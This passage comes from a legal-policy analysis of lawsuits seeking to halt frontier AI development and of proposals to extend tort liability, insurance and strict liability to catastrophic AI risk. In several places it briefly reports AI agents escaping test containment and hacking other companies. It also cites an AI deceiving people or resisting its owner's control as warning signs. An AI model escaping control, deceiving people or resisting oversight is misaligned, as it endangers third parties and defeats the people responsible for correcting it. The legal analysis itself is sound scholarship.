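The groups can reply that none of these authorities can currently refuse permission to train a model. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed on September 29, asks companies to commission outside safety checks but has no compulsory timetable or penalties. In *Arce v. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan* (2010), an appeals court overruled a judge who had declined a UCL case, reasoning that deciding whether a company broke the law is an ordinary job for a court. This reply works better for the hacking claim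 than for the claim that AI development is unfair.

*Juliana v. United States* is the most discouraging precedent for the groups. Twenty-one young people sued the federal government in Oregon in 2015 over climate change, asking a judge to order a plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit accepted that some of them had been injured and that government policy had contributed. It still ruled against them 2–1, because a judge would have had to supervise the plan for decades and make decisions that belong to Congress and the President.

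The young people then asked only for a declaration that the government had violated their rights. In *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Stay* (2024), they accused the Justice Department of using its most aggressive tactics to keep them from a trial. The Ninth Circuit ordered the case dismissed that May, and in 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear it, so the case never went to trial.

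*Juliana* does not bind a California court, because the Ninth Circuit applied the federal test for redressability. The groups can also argue that ordering five companies not to build something is simpler than redesigning a country's energy system. The order itself would be simpler, but its economic effects might be just as wide, and a judge would still have to decide when AI had become safe enough to lift the order.

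Judges have stopped a new technology before, though on a smaller scale. In 1984 Judge John Sirica blocked the University of California from releasing genetically modified bacteria in a field, because the National Institutes of Health had not properly studied the environmental effects. He also barred the agency from approving any other such experiment. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit upheld the order blocking the release but overturned the ban on other approvals. Those plaintiffs could rely on the National Environmental Policy Act, which required the study the agency had failed to do properly. The AI groups have no such statute, and their request is closer to the ban that the appeals court overturned.

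### Federal policy and foreign rivals

No act of Congress displaces a UCL claim over AI safety (see the section on statutes). The companies could still argue that a freeze would obstruct the President's policy of staying ahead of China. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a California law that forced insurers to disclose Holocaust-era policies, because the law conflicted with the President's approach to settling claims on those policies with European governments. The groups can answer that the President had made formal agreements with foreign governments in that case, whereas staying ahead of China is only a policy preference.

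The more serious objection is the practical one that Chinese developers, and any American company the groups did not sue, would be free to continue. A Dutch case against Shell shows how a court may treat this problem. In 2021, at the request of the environmental group Milieudefensie, a court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut emissions from its business, suppliers and customers by a net 45% by 2030. The court relied on a general duty of care rather than a statutory limit.

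An appeals court overturned the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell had a duty to help limit dangerous climate change, but it found no scientific agreement on the percentage by which an individual oil company had to cut its emissions. It also reasoned that if Shell sold less fuel, other companies would sell it instead. Milieudefensie appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court.

The AI groups would have to overcome both of the appeals court's objections. Researchers have not agreed on a level of capability at which development becomes too dangerous, and the date of a lawsuit is an arbitrary place to stop. The groups have a better answer on substitution. Another oil company can sell the fuel that Shell does not, but a rival would have to develop any model that Anthropic did not build. Because the groups are suing five companies at once, an order would also keep each from taking over the others'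 work. It might delay dangerous systems even if it could not prevent them, and the groups could argue that safety researchers need the time.

The companies could also move out of California. The state's Supreme Court held in *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011) that the UCL did not cover overtime that Oracle employees from other states worked outside California. SpaceX is based in Texas and trains models in Tennessee. The other four companies are based in California, so for now a judge could regulate decisions their managers make there, even if the data centres are elsewhere.

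### The response so far

Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond to Reuters. By early December, no court appeared to have ruled on any part of it, and there was no public sign that the companies had moved it to federal court.

Moving the suit to federal court would be difficult. The groups rely on a state law, and a defendant based in California normally cannot move a case out of that state's courts just because the plaintiffs live elsewhere. The companies could try a statute that protects people acting under federal officers, perhaps by citing their work for the military, but they would have to connect that work to the conduct in the suit. Even if they got the case into federal court, winning on standing would normally just return it to state court.

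Few experts have commented publicly on the complaint. Lawyers were already doubtful about such a suit in September, judging by Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon? Not So Fast*. Hetzscholdt thinks the groups have persuasive evidence of safety problems but will find it considerably harder to justify the injunction they want.

The groups have a good chance of establishing standing under *Aetna*, and the hacking allegations may survive a motion to dismiss. The court is very unlikely to freeze development at all five companies. But if the judge allows even the hacking claim to proceed, the groups can demand records about how the companies contain their agents and what their safety staff recommended. Those records would directly concern the companies' catastrophic-risk practices, which the families suing over suicides can investigate only through GPT-4o's rushed release. The groups could then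 ask for an order based on what they found, such as a ban on testing hacking agents without independent checks on containment.

### The suit against slowing down

Two months earlier, chatbot subscribers had sued four of the same five developers, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business had illegally agreed to slow AI development, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* described the suit as an antitrust case.

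The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, so the subscribers have to prove an agreement. Their main evidence is that the companies' leaders publicly supported slowing down, but several people can express the same opinion without agreeing to act on it. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court held that similar behavior by competitors is not enough even to get past a motion to dismiss. The First Amendment also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation. Amodei had asked the government for a limited antitrust waiver for safety talks, which suggests he did not think the companies were already free to make a deal.

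If the subscribers could prove an agreement, a safety motive might not protect the companies from liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether they were right, holding that Congress had already chosen competition.

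Each company can slow down by its own decision without violating antitrust law, so the two suits do not leave the companies without a lawful option. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to the others. A court order against all five would remove that disadvantage without any agreement among them. A settlement would be riskier, because if the five companies negotiated common limits with the nonprofits, the subscribers could challenge those limits as the agreement they had alleged. A judge's signature on the settlement would not automatically protect the companies.

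## Proposals to make liability law reach catastrophic risk

Some scholars and advocacy groups would rather change liability law than ask a judge to freeze AI development. They want developers to expect to pay for the harm their models might cause, and so to take more care beforehand. Ordinary damages create this incentive fairly well for a single death but badly for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it has and some disasters would leave nobody to collect the money.

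### More harm than anyone can pay for

American regulators value preventing one death at about $10 million, so a million deaths would be a loss of about $10 trillion. At that rate, damages for 50,000 deaths would bankrupt a developer worth $500 billion, and it would lose no more if its model killed a million people. Economists call such a defendant judgment-proof. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that the threat of damages gives a company no financial reason to prevent the part of a loss that it could not pay.

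In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor at Touro, adds two more kinds of harm that courts can't compensate: human extinction and any disaster bad enough to stop the legal system from working. He also notes that courts tend to award less for a death than regulators' figures suggest, because tort law mostly ignores what a life was worth to the person who lost it.

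The four nonprofits cite Anthropic's warning to investors that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. That warning already appeared in the share-offering documents Anthropic filed on October 26, 2026 (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). EconoTimes reported that insurers may lack the expertise as well as the money (*Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Anthropic also disclosed that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

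Companies have to list risks in IPO filings, and their lawyers prefer to list too many. But Anthropic's insurance has already failed to cover one liability in full, the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The IPO then raised $81 billion, the most of any on record (Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). That would cover compensation for about 8,100 deaths at $10 million each.

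### Damages for near misses

Weil proposes to make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control and does $10 million in damage before somebody stops it, but the same failure could have killed a million people. Today the victim could recover $10 million. Weil would have the jury add punitive damages for the much larger harm that the developer risked and could never have paid for.

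The size of the award follows from a formula:

*D* = *p*(*H* − *W*)/*q*

Here *p* is the chance of a catastrophe when the developer released the model, *H* is the harm the catastrophe would do, *W* is the most the developer could pay, and *q* is the chance of a near miss that leaves someone able to sue. The top of the fraction is the expected harm that the developer could not pay for. Dividing by *q* makes up for the developer usually paying nothing, because most risky releases cause no near miss.

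In a hypothetical example, a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, of which the developer could pay $0.5 trillion. The expected uncollectable harm is $9.5 trillion divided by 10,000, or $950 million. To cover that amount when the chance of a near miss is 1 in 100, the developer must owe $95 billion for each near miss. Before the release, its expected liability is then $950 million for near misses and $50 million for the catastrophe, which together equal the full expected harm of $1 billion.

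The award depends heavily on the probabilities. In these variations, also invented, the harm and the developer's wealth stay the same:

| Chance of catastrophe | Chance of a near miss | Award per near miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | $950 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | $95 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | $9.5 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | $9.5 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $950 billion |

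Two of these awards are more than the developer has, which is the problem the formula was supposed to solve. For the developer to be able to pay, near misses must be at least (*H* − *W*)/*W* times as likely as catastrophes. If $0.5 trillion can be collected, that is 19 times as likely. But Weil says that insurance policies now tend to top out around $10 billion, and if a victim could collect only that much, near misses would have to be 999 times as likely. The proposal therefore works best for dangers that cause many small accidents first, and worst for a model that behaves well until it can do enormous damage.

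Weil would also adjust the award according to whether the precautions that would have prevented the accident would also have made the catastrophe less likely. Harm from a chatbot's bad diet advice would add little or nothing to the award. The July 2026 hack of Hugging Face would be a much stronger case, because better containment would have stopped those agents and might also stop a more dangerous one. Under Weil's proposal, Hugging Face could sue for its own modest losses and ask a jury to consider that a more dangerous agent might have escaped.

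### Who would tell the jury the odds

Weil expects each side to hire experts who would give the jury competing estimates. He would ask jurors to decide what risk the people who trained and released the particular system should have seen in it at the time, not how likely AI is to destroy humanity. The way the system failed would be part of the evidence.

There is no established method for estimating the risk that an AI release will cause a catastrophe. An engineer can estimate how often a valve fails by testing thousands of valves, but no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes. A California judge applying the *Sargon* test might exclude an expert who could not explain how they arrived at a figure such as 1 in 10,000. The most persuasive estimate would be one the developer had written down before the release.

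Weil isn't much worried about erratic juries, because a developer deciding whether to release a model cares about the average award it can expect. He argues that rough estimates are good enough if juries don't lean systematically one way. This holds for small errors, but estimates of AI risk can easily differ by a factor of 100, and errors that large do not cancel out. If half of all juries put the risk at 1 in 1,000 and half at 1 in 100,000, the average award in the example would be about $480 billion, five times what the middle estimate of 1 in 10,000 gives.

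The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a cruder rule that needs no estimate. He would multiply the damages by a fixed factor once for each warning sign present in the accident, such as the AI deceiving people or resisting its owner's control. For example, if the factor were 4 and there were five warning signs, the developer would pay 1,024 times the harm. Legislators would have to choose the factor more or less arbitrarily, but developers would know it in advance.

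Existing law on punitive damages is a bigger obstacle. Plaintiffs normally have to show malice or recklessness, so a developer that was merely careless would owe no punitive damages. A legislature could remove that requirement, but not the constitutional limits on the size of an award. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. An award of $95 billion for a $10 million injury is 9,500 times the compensation.

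The Court has sometimes allowed larger punitive awards when the defendant could have done much more harm than it did. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it said that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts, and that a jury may not punish a company for injuring people outside the case. Almost everyone a catastrophe would have killed is outside the case, so courts would probably reject Weil's full formula under current precedent. A state could try to collect the same sum as a civil penalty, but the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

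### What negligence law already covers

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposes keeping negligence as the main rule and improving it. Negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers now. It also covers more of the practices that could cause a catastrophe than product liability does, because it doesn't require a sale. A developer can be negligent by letting thieves steal a model, using a dangerous model inside the company, or publishing a model's weights, the files that let anyone run it.

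In their 2024 article, van der Merwe and colleagues described a hypothetical case in which researchers test a model by asking it to write a computer worm, which then escapes and damages millions of machines. They thought the company might well be liable under existing law. Two years later, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked another company, so the example no longer looks far-fetched.

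Courts decide what reasonable care requires partly by looking at statutes and industry standards. A developer that breaks a safety statute, or skips a test that its competitors run, gives the plaintiff strong evidence of negligence. But following industry custom isn't a complete defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which operating a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of reasonable care, even though tugs commonly sailed without one. A radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. By the same reasoning, a developer could not excuse neglecting an inexpensive safeguard by showing that its competitors neglect it too.

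One of the two gaps Ramakrishnan identifies is that negligence law seldom compensates people who lose only money or suffer only emotional harm. If a developer carelessly released an AI sales agent that defrauded a customer, the customer might have no claim against anyone. He proposes that courts recognize a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be torts or crimes if a person did them.

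The other gap is that the company holds most of the evidence of whether it was careless. Courts dealt with a similar problem in *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by. He could not know what had gone wrong inside, but barrels do not usually fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless, so the jury could infer carelessness from the accident itself. Ramakrishnan's "malfunction doctrine" would apply that idea to AI. A plaintiff who showed that a model had clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a child's suicide, could go to the jury with no other proof that the developer was careless. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

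Ramakrishnan thinks that victims of such flagrant behavior could usually find evidence of carelessness anyway. The doctrine would spare them the expense and uncertainty of looking for it, which would also get them better settlements. This helps victims but less clearly helps impact litigation, because a family that can win by showing the transcript has less need to question the safety staff, and a company that expects to lose has more reason to settle before they are questioned. The doctrine would also help less when a model worked as designed and a criminal misused it, as in most scenarios involving biological weapons.

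### Whether liability discourages safety research

Ramakrishnan's most serious warning is that liability of any kind discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. This problem is already visible in *Garcia*, where Google's own research became evidence against the company. Because society depends on developers to discover what their models can do, he calls a system that relies on liability alone "in certain respects perverse".

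Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest three changes a legislature could make. One is to require companies to investigate and document risks, as California's SB 53 now partly does. A requirement is harder to evade than an incentive, but a company can still satisfy it with shallow tests. Another is to count an investigation as evidence of reasonable care. This would reward honest work, but it would equally reward a company that documented risks at length and never acted on them.

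The third option is to replace negligence with strict liability for some risks. A developer would then have to pay for a disaster however careful it was, so a plaintiff could win ordinary damages without a memo showing that the developer knew of the danger. Such a memo could still help the plaintiff prove causation or win punitive damages. Weil's formula would give a cautious general counsel another reason to tell staff not to write down risk estimates, because an internal estimate of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000 would raise the award tenfold.

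Kierans and colleagues dispute the warning, arguing that thorough records reduce a responsible developer's liability. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, attorneys and insurers indicated that good documentation of how a company manages risk could lower its exposure and make insurance easier to get. They also note that strict documentation rules for aviation software did not stifle innovation. Their argument is convincing for a company that fixes the dangers it finds, but Ramakrishnan is right about the records that worry lawyers, which describe dangers a company found and did not fix.

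Congress could also keep some safety research out of court. In 2005, it made certain analyses of medical errors confidential so that hospital staff would report mistakes. A similar rule would encourage developers to test, but people who sue to change developers' practices would lose the documents that make suing worthwhile. Requiring developers to send the results to a regulator would reduce this harm, because someone outside the company would still see them.

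### Strict liability for catastrophes

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, published a model bill. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, as businesses that use explosives already are. The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims can't prove negligence or a defect when the evidence is inside a few companies' laboratories.

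The bill applies once a frontier model causes any of the following, in one event or over any 12 months:

- the deaths of at least 100 people
- serious injury to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- at least $1 billion in property damage

A frontier model here means a general-purpose system that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train and is powerful enough to cause such harm. Only the companies that train or control these models would be liable. Businesses that build on them, cloud providers, universities and users would be exempt, and a developer could not shift the cost to its customers by contract. If several frontier developers contributed to one model, a victim could recover full damages from any of them, and the developers would divide the cost among themselves.

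A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own or unexpectedly. If it published the weights, it would remain strictly liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those involving modified versions. Victims would have six years from discovering their injuries to sue, alone or as a class, and developers could not force them into arbitration. State attorneys general could seek civil penalties. Victims could still bring negligence and product liability claims.

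The bill removes the need to prove carelessness, but victims would still have to prove that the model caused the disaster, which is likely to be the hardest part of a case over a biological attack. The 12-month rule could also cover cases the Institute may not have intended. If one chatbot caused 100 suicides in a year, the families could argue that together they had met the threshold, though they would have to prove causation for each death.

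Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability makes a developer pay for the harm it does to strangers without letting it collect for the benefits it brings them. In a hypothetical case, releasing a model would earn its developer $100 million, bring other people $2 billion in benefits and cause $500 million in expected harm. The release would be good for society, but a strictly liable developer would lose $400 million on it. A negligence court could weigh the public benefits when deciding whether the release was reasonable. His objection is strong for ordinary harms and for models that help defend computer networks. It is weaker when the likely harm is so large that no plausible benefit would outweigh it, which is the kind of case the bill is meant to cover.

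Judges could in principle impose strict liability without a statute by treating frontier development as an abnormally dangerous activity. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they weigh how large the danger is, whether care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how valuable it is. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are reluctant to add new activities to this category and usually don't apply this form of strict liability to a dangerous product after its maker has sold it.

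### Bills already introduced

No legislature appears to have enacted the Institute's model. In 2025 a Rhode Island senator, Victoria Gu, introduced a bill that would have made developers strictly liable for some injuries to people other than their users, but it does not appear to have become law.

The most prominent federal proposal is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products nationwide, as the *Garcia* court did for one app, and let people sue developers in federal court under rules based on product liability. It would do less about catastrophic risk, because product liability still requires an injury and does not fit a model that a company uses only internally. Congress does not appear to have acted on the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

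California has already enacted one of the Institute's ideas in AB 316, which bars defendants from arguing that they are not responsible because an AI system acted autonomously. The state has also given people a right to sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. Ramakrishnan notes that legislators in Michigan and Florida have proposed similar rights for minors.

Some legislators want to protect developers instead. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would shield developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of AI, provided the developers publish information about how their models work. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that such shields remove the incentive to do more than the law requires, which is a particular problem while good safety practice remains uncertain.

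The European Commission abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025, but the EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly counts software as a product and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

### Compulsory insurance

A law could also require developers to buy insurance before they train or release a model. The insurer would be risking its own money, so it might inspect the company, charge more for dangerous practices or refuse to cover them. Managers would also have to budget for the premium this year, whereas a lawsuit may never come. The Institute's summary of its model bill includes no insurance requirement, so a developer could owe its victims trillions under that bill and have only its own assets to pay them.

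The usual precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers nuclear power. Each American operator buys about $500 million of private insurance for its plant. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a common fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion, the limit of their liability. A similar fund for AI would give each developer a financial reason to care how its rivals test their models. But as Kierans and colleagues observe, a cap on liability does not limit how much harm an accident can do. At the regulators' figure of about $10 million per death, $16 billion would compensate about 1,600 deaths.

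Insurers may not want to cover catastrophic AI risk, because they price risks from past losses and AI catastrophes have none. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, has offered them wording that excludes generative AI from general liability coverage. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the government to help build a strong market for AI insurance, which he thinks would speed up the use of AI. If no insurer offered a policy, though, requiring developers to have one would stop frontier development, as would the freeze that the four nonprofits want. Legislators who did not intend that would have to require less coverage or have the government cover the rest, and either choice would put some of the risk back on the public.

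### Suing before the disaster

The proposals differ most in how much harm must happen before anyone can go to court.

| Proposal | What must happen first | Who could then sue |
|---|---|---|
| Weil's near-miss damages | A smaller accident that could have been much worse | The accident's victims |
| Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine | An injury from a model that clearly misbehaved | The injured person |
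| Future of Life Institute's model bill | A catastrophe above the threshold | Victims and attorneys general |
| AI LEAD Act | An injury from a defective AI product | Mainly the injured person |
| Compulsory insurance | A developer operates without coverage | Whoever the statute names, probably a regulator |

Weil's proposal comes closest to what an outsider worried about catastrophe needs from liability law. It would let a court consider the larger danger while it could still be prevented, and it would make a small accident worth suing over. But only a victim of that accident could sue. Hunt could not have used the proposal, and neither could the four nonprofits unless an agent had attacked their own computers.

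The Institute's bill would allow lawsuits only after at least 100 deaths or comparable damage. Its supporters can argue that the threat of a lawsuit would push developers to prevent such a disaster. That argument holds for an accident costing $5 billion, which a large developer could pay. It fails for the worst catastrophes, because liability beyond the amount that would bankrupt a company adds no further deterrence.

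Compulsory insurance is the only proposal in the table that sets a requirement a developer could violate before hurting anyone. A regulator could take an uninsured company to court on the first day of training. In California, a private group that had lost money might also argue that operating without the required insurance was an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The judge would only have to check whether the company had a valid policy, not estimate the chance of extinction.

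Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is not enough and that the country urgently needs regulators or neutral experts who can check developers' work in advance. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outside organizations, according to Ortutay. He wants the government to block the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. If Congress passed such a law and let outsiders enforce it, they could sue a developer for skipping a required test before any disaster occurred.
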